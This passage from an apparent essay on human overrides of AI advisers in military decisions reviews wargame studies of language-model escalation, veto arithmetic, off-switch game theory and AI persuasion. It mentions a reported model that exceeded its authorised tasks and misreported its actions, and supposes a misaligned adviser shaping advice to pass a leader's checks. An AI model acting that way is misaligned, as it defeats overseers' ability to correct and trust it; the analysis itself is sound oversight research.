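People may be able to close some of the gap by studying what the programs do. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. To grade the moves, Shin and colleagues had a superhuman program generate 58 billion alternative continuations and compared the resulting chances of winning. They found that professionals' decisions may have improved after programs like AlphaGo appeared, and that the improvement was associated with more moves that nobody had played before.

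A competitive Go player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale (2025) disagrees, arguing in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the same data suggest the programs have had minimal effect on human performance. The method also relies on a program to do the grading, so a player who memorises openings that a program rates highly will score better without necessarily understanding them.

Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo shows that memorised advice can help a player until the opponent does something new. Shin received two extra stones, worth about 18 points. In the first game, he struggled with an unfamiliar move by KataGo, later miscalculated, and lost. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* (2026) reports that in the second game he followed a sequence of more than 50 moves, of a type that entered Go after AlphaGo, without an error. This settled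 a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to complicate the game, and Shin won by 4.5 points.

At the start of these games, the broadcasters' computer models gave him a 99% chance of winning, although he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice with the same head start. The models presumably calculated the odds as if both sides would play like a program, much as the strong engine did when choosing moves for the simulated chess team.

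International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) reports that, before the match against KataGo, Shin said beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible". The commentator Park Jung-sang credited the win to ten years of training with AI, and thought that without it, winning would have been difficult even with a three-stone head start. He may be right, but we can't tell from one short match how much of the improvement came from the programs.

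In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people a program's ideas directly. They developed a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and looked for concepts that seemed to go beyond what human players knew. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. This is encouraging evidence that people can learn to understand some superhuman advice. But the study taught only four people, all among the best chess players in the world, and solving selected positions is easier than knowing when a concept applies in a real game.

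Learning from an adviser could also make people worse at catching its errors, if they picked up its blind spots along with its skill. This doesn't seem to have happened with the ring, which amateurs still handle easily even though many players train with KataGo. But Go players also learn from human teachers and opponents, and officers who had trained only with their AI adviser would lack that protection.

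## Wargames: language models compared with human players

Chess and Go programs beat every human player, but they can only play board games. Military staffs have begun to consult language models, and researchers often test these models' strategic choices in *wargames*, in which players make decisions for a government or a commander in a made-up conflict. Most of these studies measure how aggressive a model is, which doesn't show how good its advice would be, because an aggressive plan can be right. Comparing models with human experts still helps a leader see where a model's advice is likely to differ from what officers would recommend.

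### The studies of 2024

*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Stanford HAI, 2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, describes a game with eight nations, all run by the same language model. On each turn a nation could take up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model worked out the consequences. All five models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, an unfinished version of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2) escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, though rarely. The unfinished GPT-4 was the most aggressive, and the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). No people played this game, so the results don't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

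In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models the same wargame. They divided 214 national-security experts into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where many small Chinese militia boats faced an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, protect the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played separately from the humans. Each model wrote a discussion among an imaginary team of six and then chose that team's recommendations.

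The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. By this count the more capable models resembled the experts less, but the count gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 was more willing than the other two to fire at the Chinese boats, and that difference would matter more to a president than several mismatches over intelligence gathering.

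The models also responded differently to the president's three priorities. When the researchers added these to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese boats more often, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. The only change in GPT-4 and GPT-4o was that they became less likely to recommend holding fire. GPT-3.5 may have given more weight to protecting the Americans, which came first on the list, but a president who wanted all three would have had good reason to question its advice.

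Between the two moves, the president used a new AI-enabled weapon regardless of the team's recommendation, and a misfire caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The researchers scripted these events, so the president's decision is not evidence about overrides, but the accident let them see whether cautious teams stayed cautious afterward.

| Players | Aggressive on move two after an aggressive first move | Aggressive on move two after a de-escalatory first move |
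|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Experts who had begun cautiously were less likely than the models to turn aggressive, although the difference between them and GPT-4 is small enough to be due to chance. Most of these experts still took some aggressive action after the accident. Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best choice, so it can't show which advice a president should have followed.

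### Nuclear crises between models

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three newer models lead rival nuclear powers in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each leader predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

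| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level. Signalling starts when a leader announces that nuclear weapons are under consideration, and both sides did at least this in 95% of games. Tactical use starts with a nuclear strike on a military target. Each model reached that level in 64% to 86% of its games, and at least one side did so in 95% of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95% for mutual signalling and then quotes Payne giving 95% for tactical use. These are two separate results from his paper.

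The figures for tactical use may also include some games without a nuclear strike. Payne's category appears to cover every option from a limited strike upwards, and two of the higher options are only threats to attack cities.

An accident rule also made the results look more aggressive. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level option, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. These accidents happened in 86% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of this rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the game turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in a scenario where leaders were told they faced certain destruction unless they struck first.

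Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model chose, accounting for about 7% of choices, was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis. Payne suggests that training may have left the models unable to give in, or that they may have predicted that any concession would ruin their reputation.

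The scoring offers a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A big enough lead won the game outright. A concession therefore usually lost territory at once, and because both sides moved simultaneously, neither could trade one for anything. The rules also gave little weight to threats against cities until someone had used a tactical weapon, which made using such a weapon more attractive. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, not their point values, but they could see how much territory each turn had won or lost. The list of options also left out secret bargains like the one that helped Kennedy end the Cuban crisis.

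Claude won the most games. It usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but in most of its moves at the higher levels of escalation it went further than it had announced. The game permitted bluffing, so this is weak evidence about whether Claude would mislead a leader it was advising.

GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and never beat another model in them, but when games had a deadline it reached tactical nuclear use every time and won 75% of them. Its opponents didn't anticipate the change. Near the end of a 12-turn game, Claude had a commanding lead and thought GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking", because GPT-5.2 had not followed through on an earlier nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out strike and won. Claude's forecasts were the most accurate of the three models, but here it relied on GPT-5.2's earlier restraint,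 which the deadline gave GPT-5.2 a reason to abandon. Even a leader who predicts poorly could have asked an adviser what a losing opponent would do on the last turn.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. One scenario included the threat of an imminent nuclear attack and another the threat of the regime's destruction, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the danger as well as the deadline.

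### One model, very different answers

Jensen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, one of eight models in their Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, and it hardly ever recommended using nuclear weapons. The benchmark asked each model to recommend one of five actions to a real nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats.

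The advice depended heavily on which state received it. Averaged across the models, North Korea got a nuclear recommendation 31% of the time and the United States 10%. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference is not necessarily bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 4 to 8 percentage points in three of the models, including GPT-5.2.

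On 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who rejected such a model's recommendation to make a nuclear threat might have received different advice by asking again, so it is hard to say what the leader overruled. A single recommendation is better treated as one sample of the model's advice, and the leader's staff could ask the question many times and report how often it gave each answer.

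Jensen and colleagues also let the models reject all the listed options on a small sample of the prompts. In the escalation scenarios, the models rejected them in 12 of 64 answers. Their alternatives mostly combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A fixed list can therefore hide part of what a model would have advised, and a leader who dislikes every option could start by asking for others.

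*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country with nuclear weapons, whose opponent had none and couldn't retaliate. The instructions described the exercise as a board game, didn't mention civilians or morality, and told the adviser that its leadership expected it to win. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory. In one version, the country was so far ahead that it would win without a strike, but GPT-5.2 still recommended one in all 30 English runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended one in that version.

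| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Benchmark: recommend a course of action to a real state | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne's games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne's games with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent's game: advise a country that expects to win | 93% to 100% of answers |

These rates are not directly comparable, because a model makes many choices in a game and needs to choose nuclear use only once to count in Payne's figures. But this doesn't explain the whole difference. Payne's games with a deadline lasted about 11 turns on average. A model with an independent 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in only about 20% of games of that length.

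So the same model can look cautious or reckless depending on the situation and the goal researchers give it. In Touchent's game, a president would have had a strong case for refusing the unnecessary strike, but the advice was correct for the question the adviser was given, because its instructions were to win and left out the people who would die. The problem resembles AlphaGo's disregard for the margin of victory, and the leader could state the real goals and ask again before overruling the adviser.

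### Why do the models escalate?

Researchers disagree about whether the aggression comes from the models' training text, the models themselves or the games. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the training text. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports their argument that writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and reasons to escalate, and has relatively little about how to step back. Payne puts more emphasis on the models themselves. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the goals set by the game are responsible.

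League and Dawson base their suspicion on a small experiment they ran. AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. They avoided war but staged some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided both. But when Red had instructions to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use.

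The third game is suggestive because its main change was Red's objective. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell which explanation is right. Suppose they had run two versions three times each, and only the three runs with the objective had ended in nuclear use. Even if the objective made no difference, three nuclear results among six runs would all fall in that version by chance one time in 20. Payne's players also had goals and chose from a list. League and Dawson's game differed in both respects, so it can't show which of them made Payne's games more violent.

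A wargame run by George Mason University's National Security Institute in November 2025 also suggests that a model's instructions affect how it plays. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game, in which 15 NATO defence attachés and other military representatives played against ChatGPT as Russia after a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters. ChatGPT's instructions included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. It sent armed coastguard ships, cut oil exports and staged footage for the media, but never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia thought it was calmer than the real Kremlin. This was one game with one model, and nobody ran it again without the penalty, so the penalty is only a likely explanation for the model's restraint.

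There is also evidence for the other two explanations. In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities and finished in 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The scenario and scoring were the same, so the models must have contributed to the difference. Payne thinks human feedback may have made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until it faced certain defeat, but he can't check this without access to OpenAI's training records. The unfinished GPT-4's behaviour in Rivera's game fits the idea that such feedback restrains models, though this is evidence from only one model.

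Touchent's results give some support to Panda and Reddie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the unnecessary strike in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In another test, where the prompt was always in English, Sonnet recommended a launch in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons contains more about their victims. That would fit the results, but he could not inspect the training data, and five of the nine models recommended launching in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

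All three explanations could be partly right. A model may learn arguments for escalation from its training text, later training may affect how readily it acts on them, and the game's goals may determine whether escalating is useful. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only whether the players have assigned goals and whether they choose from a list. That would measure the effect of the game, but several models would be needed to measure the effect of training. As they point out, running the same model a thousand times would only make a biased result more precise, without revealing the bias.

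The cause of the models' aggression would affect what a leader should do. If it comes from the goals the models were given, the leader can restate them. If it is specific to one model, the government can choose another. If it comes from text that nearly all models are trained on, a replacement may give the same bad advice, and the leader will need a veto more.

Even a proven bias would not by itself justify rejecting all advice to escalate. Suppose an adviser faces 100 decisions, each with two options, and is right in 95. It recommends escalation in 10 of the 100, and four of its five errors are among those 10. A leader who vetoed every escalation would correct four decisions and spoil six. The veto would do more good than harm only if a mistaken escalation did more than one and a half times as much harm as a justified one did good. This condition is easy to believe for a nuclear strike but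 less obvious for moving a fleet.

### How people behave in nuclear wargames

The claim that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons needs evidence about people. Payne compares his models with real leaders, none of whom has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But he admits that 80 years may be too short to show how strong the taboo is, because we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use.

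In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly used declassified records of older American wargames to study whether officials and officers would use nuclear weapons. He found that they were reluctant to, even against opponents who had none. Real leaders might be even more reluctant, because the players knew that nobody would really die, and League and Dawson note that games push human players towards action in a way that real life doesn't.

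A 2021 study by Emery looked at wargaming in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Lamparth and colleagues cite it as evidence that replacing human players with computer models made play more "rational" but also increased the use of nuclear weapons. The usual explanation is that the computers lacked moral values and empathy. But those early computer models were nothing like today's language models, so the resemblance to Payne's results may be a coincidence.

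None of these comparisons is entirely fair to the language models. In Payne's game, the more aggressive move gained territory and nuclear war carried no penalty for civilian deaths. The officials in Pauly's records were not playing that game, and people might also use nuclear weapons freely under its rules. The most direct test would be to have experts play Payne's scenarios with the same options, scoring and accident rule. Jensen and colleagues recommend a similar test for their benchmark.

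### Testing the override itself

The models in these studies led countries, wrote discussions among imaginary advisers, or picked a recommendation from a list. None of the studies tested whether human leaders who could overrule a model got better results than leaders who had to follow it. Newer models have also replaced the ones in these studies.

A wargame could test overrides directly. Researchers would give human leaders an AI adviser, randomly require some to follow its recommendations while letting others reject them, and compare the results. They would need to agree beforehand on what counted as success, and the opponent would have to react realistically to plans the adviser had not recommended. Adding a third group that could question the adviser but not overrule it would let researchers measure the benefit of dialogue separately.

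Such an experiment would need many players. Suppose leaders who must follow the adviser succeed in 60% of games, and leaders who may overrule it succeed in 50%. Researchers would need about 385 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. That is around 3,400 experts if the teams are the size of those in the Taiwan game. With the 48 teams that Lamparth and colleagues assembled, researchers could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 70% against 30%.

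Using language models to play the leaders would be much cheaper than using human players, but they would probably be poor substitutes. Lamparth and colleagues told their models in one test that every member of a team was a strict pacifist, and in another that every member was an aggressive sociopath, but the two kinds of team did not make significantly different choices.

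## Overrides as protection against a misaligned adviser

A leader who distrusts an aggressive recommendation can restate the country's goals and ask again, but this helps only if the adviser pursues the goals the leader states. A *misaligned* adviser pursues other goals, which a clearer briefing won't change.

A mistaken adviser errs more or less at random, on large and small matters and towards both boldness and caution, while a misaligned adviser gives bad advice where its goals conflict with the leader's. Suppose an adviser favours prolonging a war. It would plan supply convoys as well as anyone, because it and the leader both need the convoys to arrive, and its advice would go wrong only when the enemy offered a ceasefire. Such an adviser could be right 99% of the time and still be wrong about whether to accept the ceasefire, the decision that matters most.

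A good record on minor questions is therefore weak evidence that an adviser is aligned. Suppose a leader starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the adviser is misaligned, and then sees it give good advice on 300 minor questions. If a misaligned adviser would give bad advice on one such question in 100, it would have only about a 5% chance of producing this record, and the leader could lower the 1% estimate to about 0.05%. But if a misaligned adviser would handle minor questions as well as an aligned one does, both are equally likely to produce the record, and the estimate should stay at 1%.

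A mistaken adviser also can't deliberately hide a flaw it hasn't detected. Amateurs could see KataGo's blunders by counting the empty points around its stones. If a misaligned adviser can predict what the leader will check, it could shape its advice to pass those checks, and the leader might then catch the most harmful advice least often.

Developers already see milder versions of the problem. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in those tests the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks and did not accurately disclose what it had done.

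### The insurance calculation

A veto against such an adviser works like insurance, because the leader accepts a regular small cost to avoid a rare large one. Let m be the probability that the adviser is misaligned and is recommending something that would cost the country L. The leader vetoes that advice with probability v. If the adviser is aligned, the leader wrongly vetoes its good advice at rate f, which costs C each time. Vetoes pay on average if

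m·v·L > (1 − m)·f·C.

With m = 0.01, v = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the leader prevents a disaster in 3 of every 1,000 such decisions and overrides good advice in 99. The veto therefore does more good than harm only if L is more than 33 times C. A needless war with a nuclear power is easily 33 times as bad as a week's delay to a sound operation, but a badly sited supply depot is not that much worse than such a delay. The result also depends heavily on m, which nobody knows how to measure. If m were 0.001, L would have to exceed 333 times C.

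The case for the veto weakens as v falls. At v = 0.1, the leader vetoes harmful and good advice equally often, and the veto helps only if L exceeds 99 times C. But a leader whose vetoes are no better than random would do better to refuse all recommendations of that kind, which raises both v and f to 1. The table compares the three policies, keeping m at 0.01 and f at 0.1.

| Chance of catching harmful advice (v) | Accept everything | Veto case by case | Refuse everything of this kind |
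|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | L below 33C | L from 33C to 127C | L above 127C |
| 0.2 | L below 50C | L from 50C to 111C | L above 111C |
| 0.1 | L below 99C | Never best | L above 99C |
| 0.03 | L below 99C | Never best | L above 99C |

When the leader judges badly and the possible loss is large enough, a fixed rule protects the country better than the leader's judgment does.

The calculation also assumes that a misaligned adviser would cause harm on the decision the leader is considering. If it did so on only one decision in 100, and the leader vetoed at the same rates on all of them, the total loss from false vetoes would be about 100 times as large, and L would have to exceed about 3,300 times C. A leader who worries about misalignment should therefore save this kind of veto for the few decisions on which a misaligned adviser could do enormous damage.

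### Why a machine might accept a veto

The calculation assumes that a veto stops the action. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have reason to let a person stop it. In their game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to the human it serves. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the human.

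Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to her, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, and she knows the value and chooses rationally, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −6. Waiting is therefore worth 5 on average, 3 more than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps because her choice gives the robot information about her aims that it didn't have.

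The gain shrinks if she makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 5 − 8e, which is better than acting at once only if she errs less than 37.5% of the time. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, she must err less than about 3% of the time for waiting to be better. This is the basic override condition, derived from the robot's side.

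Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here E[π′] measures how strongly her permission depends on the action's real value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if her interventions were random. The paper's example of a negative result is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

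A superhuman adviser would move the leader closer to the toddler's position, because it would be surer of its plans and the leader would be a relatively worse judge of them. Designers can't solve this by making the adviser permanently unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot became less useful when it was more uncertain than the evidence justified, especially if it had many actions to choose from.

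The original game also assumes that the human has all the information the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It proves that when the human does have all the robot's information, the robot can always leave the decision to her without loss. It also proves that the robot never needs to leave the decision to her if it has all the information she has.

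When each side knows something the other doesn't, the best arrangement is for the machine to ask the human in some cases and act alone in others. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a program is about to run code that deletes a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer is an old or a new version, and only the program knows which version the code suits. Modern code crashes an old computer, while old code just fails on a new one. Asking the user every time is worth 1 on average, but asking only about modern code, and running old code without asking, is worth 1.75. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make it best for the machine to ask her less.

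In all these games, the machine has the same goals as the human. The games help explain how to build an adviser that would accept a veto, but they are not evidence that a veto would restrain an adviser with settled goals of its own. Garber and colleagues' result also means that a leader can justify a veto over a fully informed adviser only on the ground that its goals might be wrong, not that it might have missed something.

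### When the machine's model of the leader is wrong

An adviser can have the wrong goals without anyone intending it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders from a person and tries to infer from them what she wants. People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own aims. The paper proves that a robot with a correct model of such a person does better, on average, by acting on its estimate of her aims than by obeying every order. The robot gains this advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

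The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, such a robot disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should for now make robots err on the side of obedience, and that including too many considerations in the model is much safer than including too few.

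Suppose an adviser assumes that a president cares only about casualties and territory, and tries to infer how she weighs one against the other. She orders a relief operation that will lose lives and gain no territory, because it will keep an ally in the war. No weighting of the two can explain her order, so the adviser would treat it as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect that its model of the human's preferences was incomplete. The robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked how many of them the model could explain. If the model explained too few, the robot kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when its model was incomplete, and no worse when the model was complete. A military adviser could apply a similar check to a leader's overrides and report the ones it couldn't explain, so that its developers would know where to look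 for a missing aim. But the simulated humans had simple, fixed preferences, and a real leader's preferences can change during a war.

### What an adviser with other aims can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an adviser whose aims are known to differ from the listener's can credibly report only the range in which the truth lies, and that the ranges become more informative as the two sides' aims grow closer. This is why the adviser in the earlier example, who always wanted 5,000 more troops than were best for the leader, could indicate only three ranges between 0 and 100,000.

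*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) derives the rule behind that example, which is that each range is wider than the one below it by four times the adviser's bias. An adviser who wants 1,000 extra troops can distinguish up to seven ranges. One who wants 10,000 extra can say only whether the right number is above or below 30,000. With a bias of 25,000 or more, the adviser can't credibly say anything about the number. An adviser who wants war whatever the facts are can't credibly warn of danger either, because it would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real.

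An adviser that is biased on one question may still be informative about another. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to take either one. The seller can credibly say which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and leaves both sides better off. By the same reasoning, if an adviser is biased toward launching some operation, a leader might trust it on which of two operations is better, but not on whether to launch either. That trust would be fragile, because even a slight preference for one operation could determine which one the adviser called better.

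These results assume that the leader knows the adviser's bias. Clemenceau knew that Foch wanted the Rhine and could discount his arguments. A leader who wrongly thinks an adviser shares her aims will accept its figure and send 5,000 too many troops. This mistake is the more likely danger with an AI system that has given good advice for years. The results also apply only to claims the leader can't verify. If staff can check the adviser's evidence against sources it doesn't control, the leader can still learn a great deal from a biased adviser.

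### An adviser that argues better than people do

A very able adviser might also talk the leader out of a sound objection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal out of 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system. Competitive debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, did paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers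 did.

The advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

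A government could therefore require its AI adviser to submit short papers, as many officials already do, and have staff check each claim before the leader sees it. That would probably help, but in the experiment it only made the AI about as persuasive as elite debaters, who still changed people's minds. Waiting before making a decision might help less. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, but few crises last that long, and the study doesn't show how much of the effect fades overnight.

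The participants were members of the public talking to strangers about domestic policy. A president with a staff, a settled view and much more at stake may be harder to persuade. An aligned adviser would also do some good by talking the leader out of false vetoes. If v and f both fell by half, L would still have to exceed 33 times C, but the veto would prevent only half as many disasters. The protection would weaken most if a misaligned adviser argued harder for harmful advice than an aligned one did for good advice, because v would then fall faster than f.

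### A leader who cannot judge the advice

Critics can object that a leader who can't judge an adviser's military reasoning can't catch it acting in bad faith either. This objection is largely right about case-by-case vetoes. If bad advice looks as good as the rest, v is no higher than f, and the leader's judgment adds nothing, as the table shows.

But the leader may recognise a dangerous kind of action without being able to judge the plan. Anyone can see that a recommendation involves using nuclear weapons first, attacking another nuclear power's territory or giving the adviser direct control of forces. A government could decide in peacetime that no AI recommendation is enough to authorise such an action, however convincing its reasons. If the leader kept to that rule, v would be close to 1 in those cases.

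The rule also blocks good advice, which is most of the advice if m is 0.01. It covers only the dangers that someone thought of beforehand, and it does little about harm that builds up through many small decisions. A government can block less good advice by making the rule conditional, so that the action goes ahead if people who have not relied on the adviser confirm the facts behind it. Rival advisers could provide another check if they don't share the first one's faults.

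The economics of delegation partly supports this kind of veto. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* makes an exception for extreme conflicts of interest, and an adviser willing to start a needless war would fall under it. But the leader doesn't know whether there is any conflict, so for most decisions the veto will have its usual drawbacks.

### Stopping an action or replacing it

A veto is safer than a substitution when the adviser is misaligned. To make a substitution, the leader needs a better plan, and may have to build it from intelligence, maps and estimates that the same adviser prepared. A leader who rightly suspected the adviser could still order something disastrous, just as Lincoln rightly lost confidence in McClellan but chose a poor replacement.

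The veto is most useful when the action is irreversible and waiting does little harm. Nobody can undo a mistaken strike, but if the leader refuses a strike on Monday and learns on Wednesday that it was justified, the air force can often still carry it out, perhaps with higher losses. C is then only the harm caused by the delay.

Inaction can be dangerous too. If an enemy really is about to attack, a two-day delay might let it destroy the air force on the ground. Suppose that loss would be a tenth as bad as the needless war the leader fears. L is then only 10 times C, well short of the 33 needed in the example, and the leader should take the advice unless there is a particular reason for suspicion.

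A veto gives no protection when the harmful advice is to do nothing. Until the day before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence rated war as unlikely, and the government had not called up most of its reserves. That was an honest mistake, but a misaligned adviser could give the same reassurance. A leader who doubted it would have to order some action instead, preferably one that is cheap and easy to undo, such as extra reconnaissance, a higher state of alert or a partial call-up. Even these carry some risk, since an opponent may see a call-up as preparation to attack, as governments did in 1914.

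Governments can also act long before a crisis to make waiting less dangerous. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines at sea can still retaliate after a first strike, so its leader can refuse to launch on a machine's warning and wait for confirmation. A leader whose only missiles are in silos at known locations may have less than half an hour to decide, and would take a far greater risk by refusing.

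## Competing teams and competing AI advisers

A leader who can't judge a military plan herself can ask a second adviser to look for its flaws. Suppose two AI advisers are each right 95% of the time on choices between two options, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 9.5% of decisions, and when they do, each is equally likely to be right. A leader who learns only that they disagree should lower her confidence in the first adviser from 95% to 50%. To overrule it, she then needs an h/f ratio above 1 instead of above 19, so any ability to tell which side has the better case will help her. If she picks the right side in 70% of the disagreements, her overall accuracy rises from 95% to 96.9%.

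A rival adviser helps only if it is nearly as good as the first. If the rival is right only 80% of the time, the first adviser will still be right in about 83% of their disagreements, so a leader who picks the right side 70% of the time would do better to ignore the rival. The disagreement also has to be genuine. If someone has told the advisers to take opposite sides, they will disagree whether or not the first is wrong, and the leader will have only their arguments to go on.

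### Project Solarium

Governments have tried using competing teams of human advisers, and admirers of the method usually cite Project Solarium. In May 1953, Dwight Eisenhower had been president for less than four months and had inherited a policy of containing the Soviet Union, which some in his party thought too passive, and a defence budget he thought too large to sustain. His treasury secretary, George Humphrey, said that to face the Soviet threat for a long time "we must spend less than we now are spending", according to the National Park Service.

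*Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023) traces the exercise to a meeting between Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in the White House solarium. They decided to have three task forces each argue for a different strategy. According to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Advise the President* (2025), Eisenhower outlined the procedure, set out the options and recommended some of the participants.

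The council's executive secretary, James Lay, in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)*, summarised what each team had to defend:

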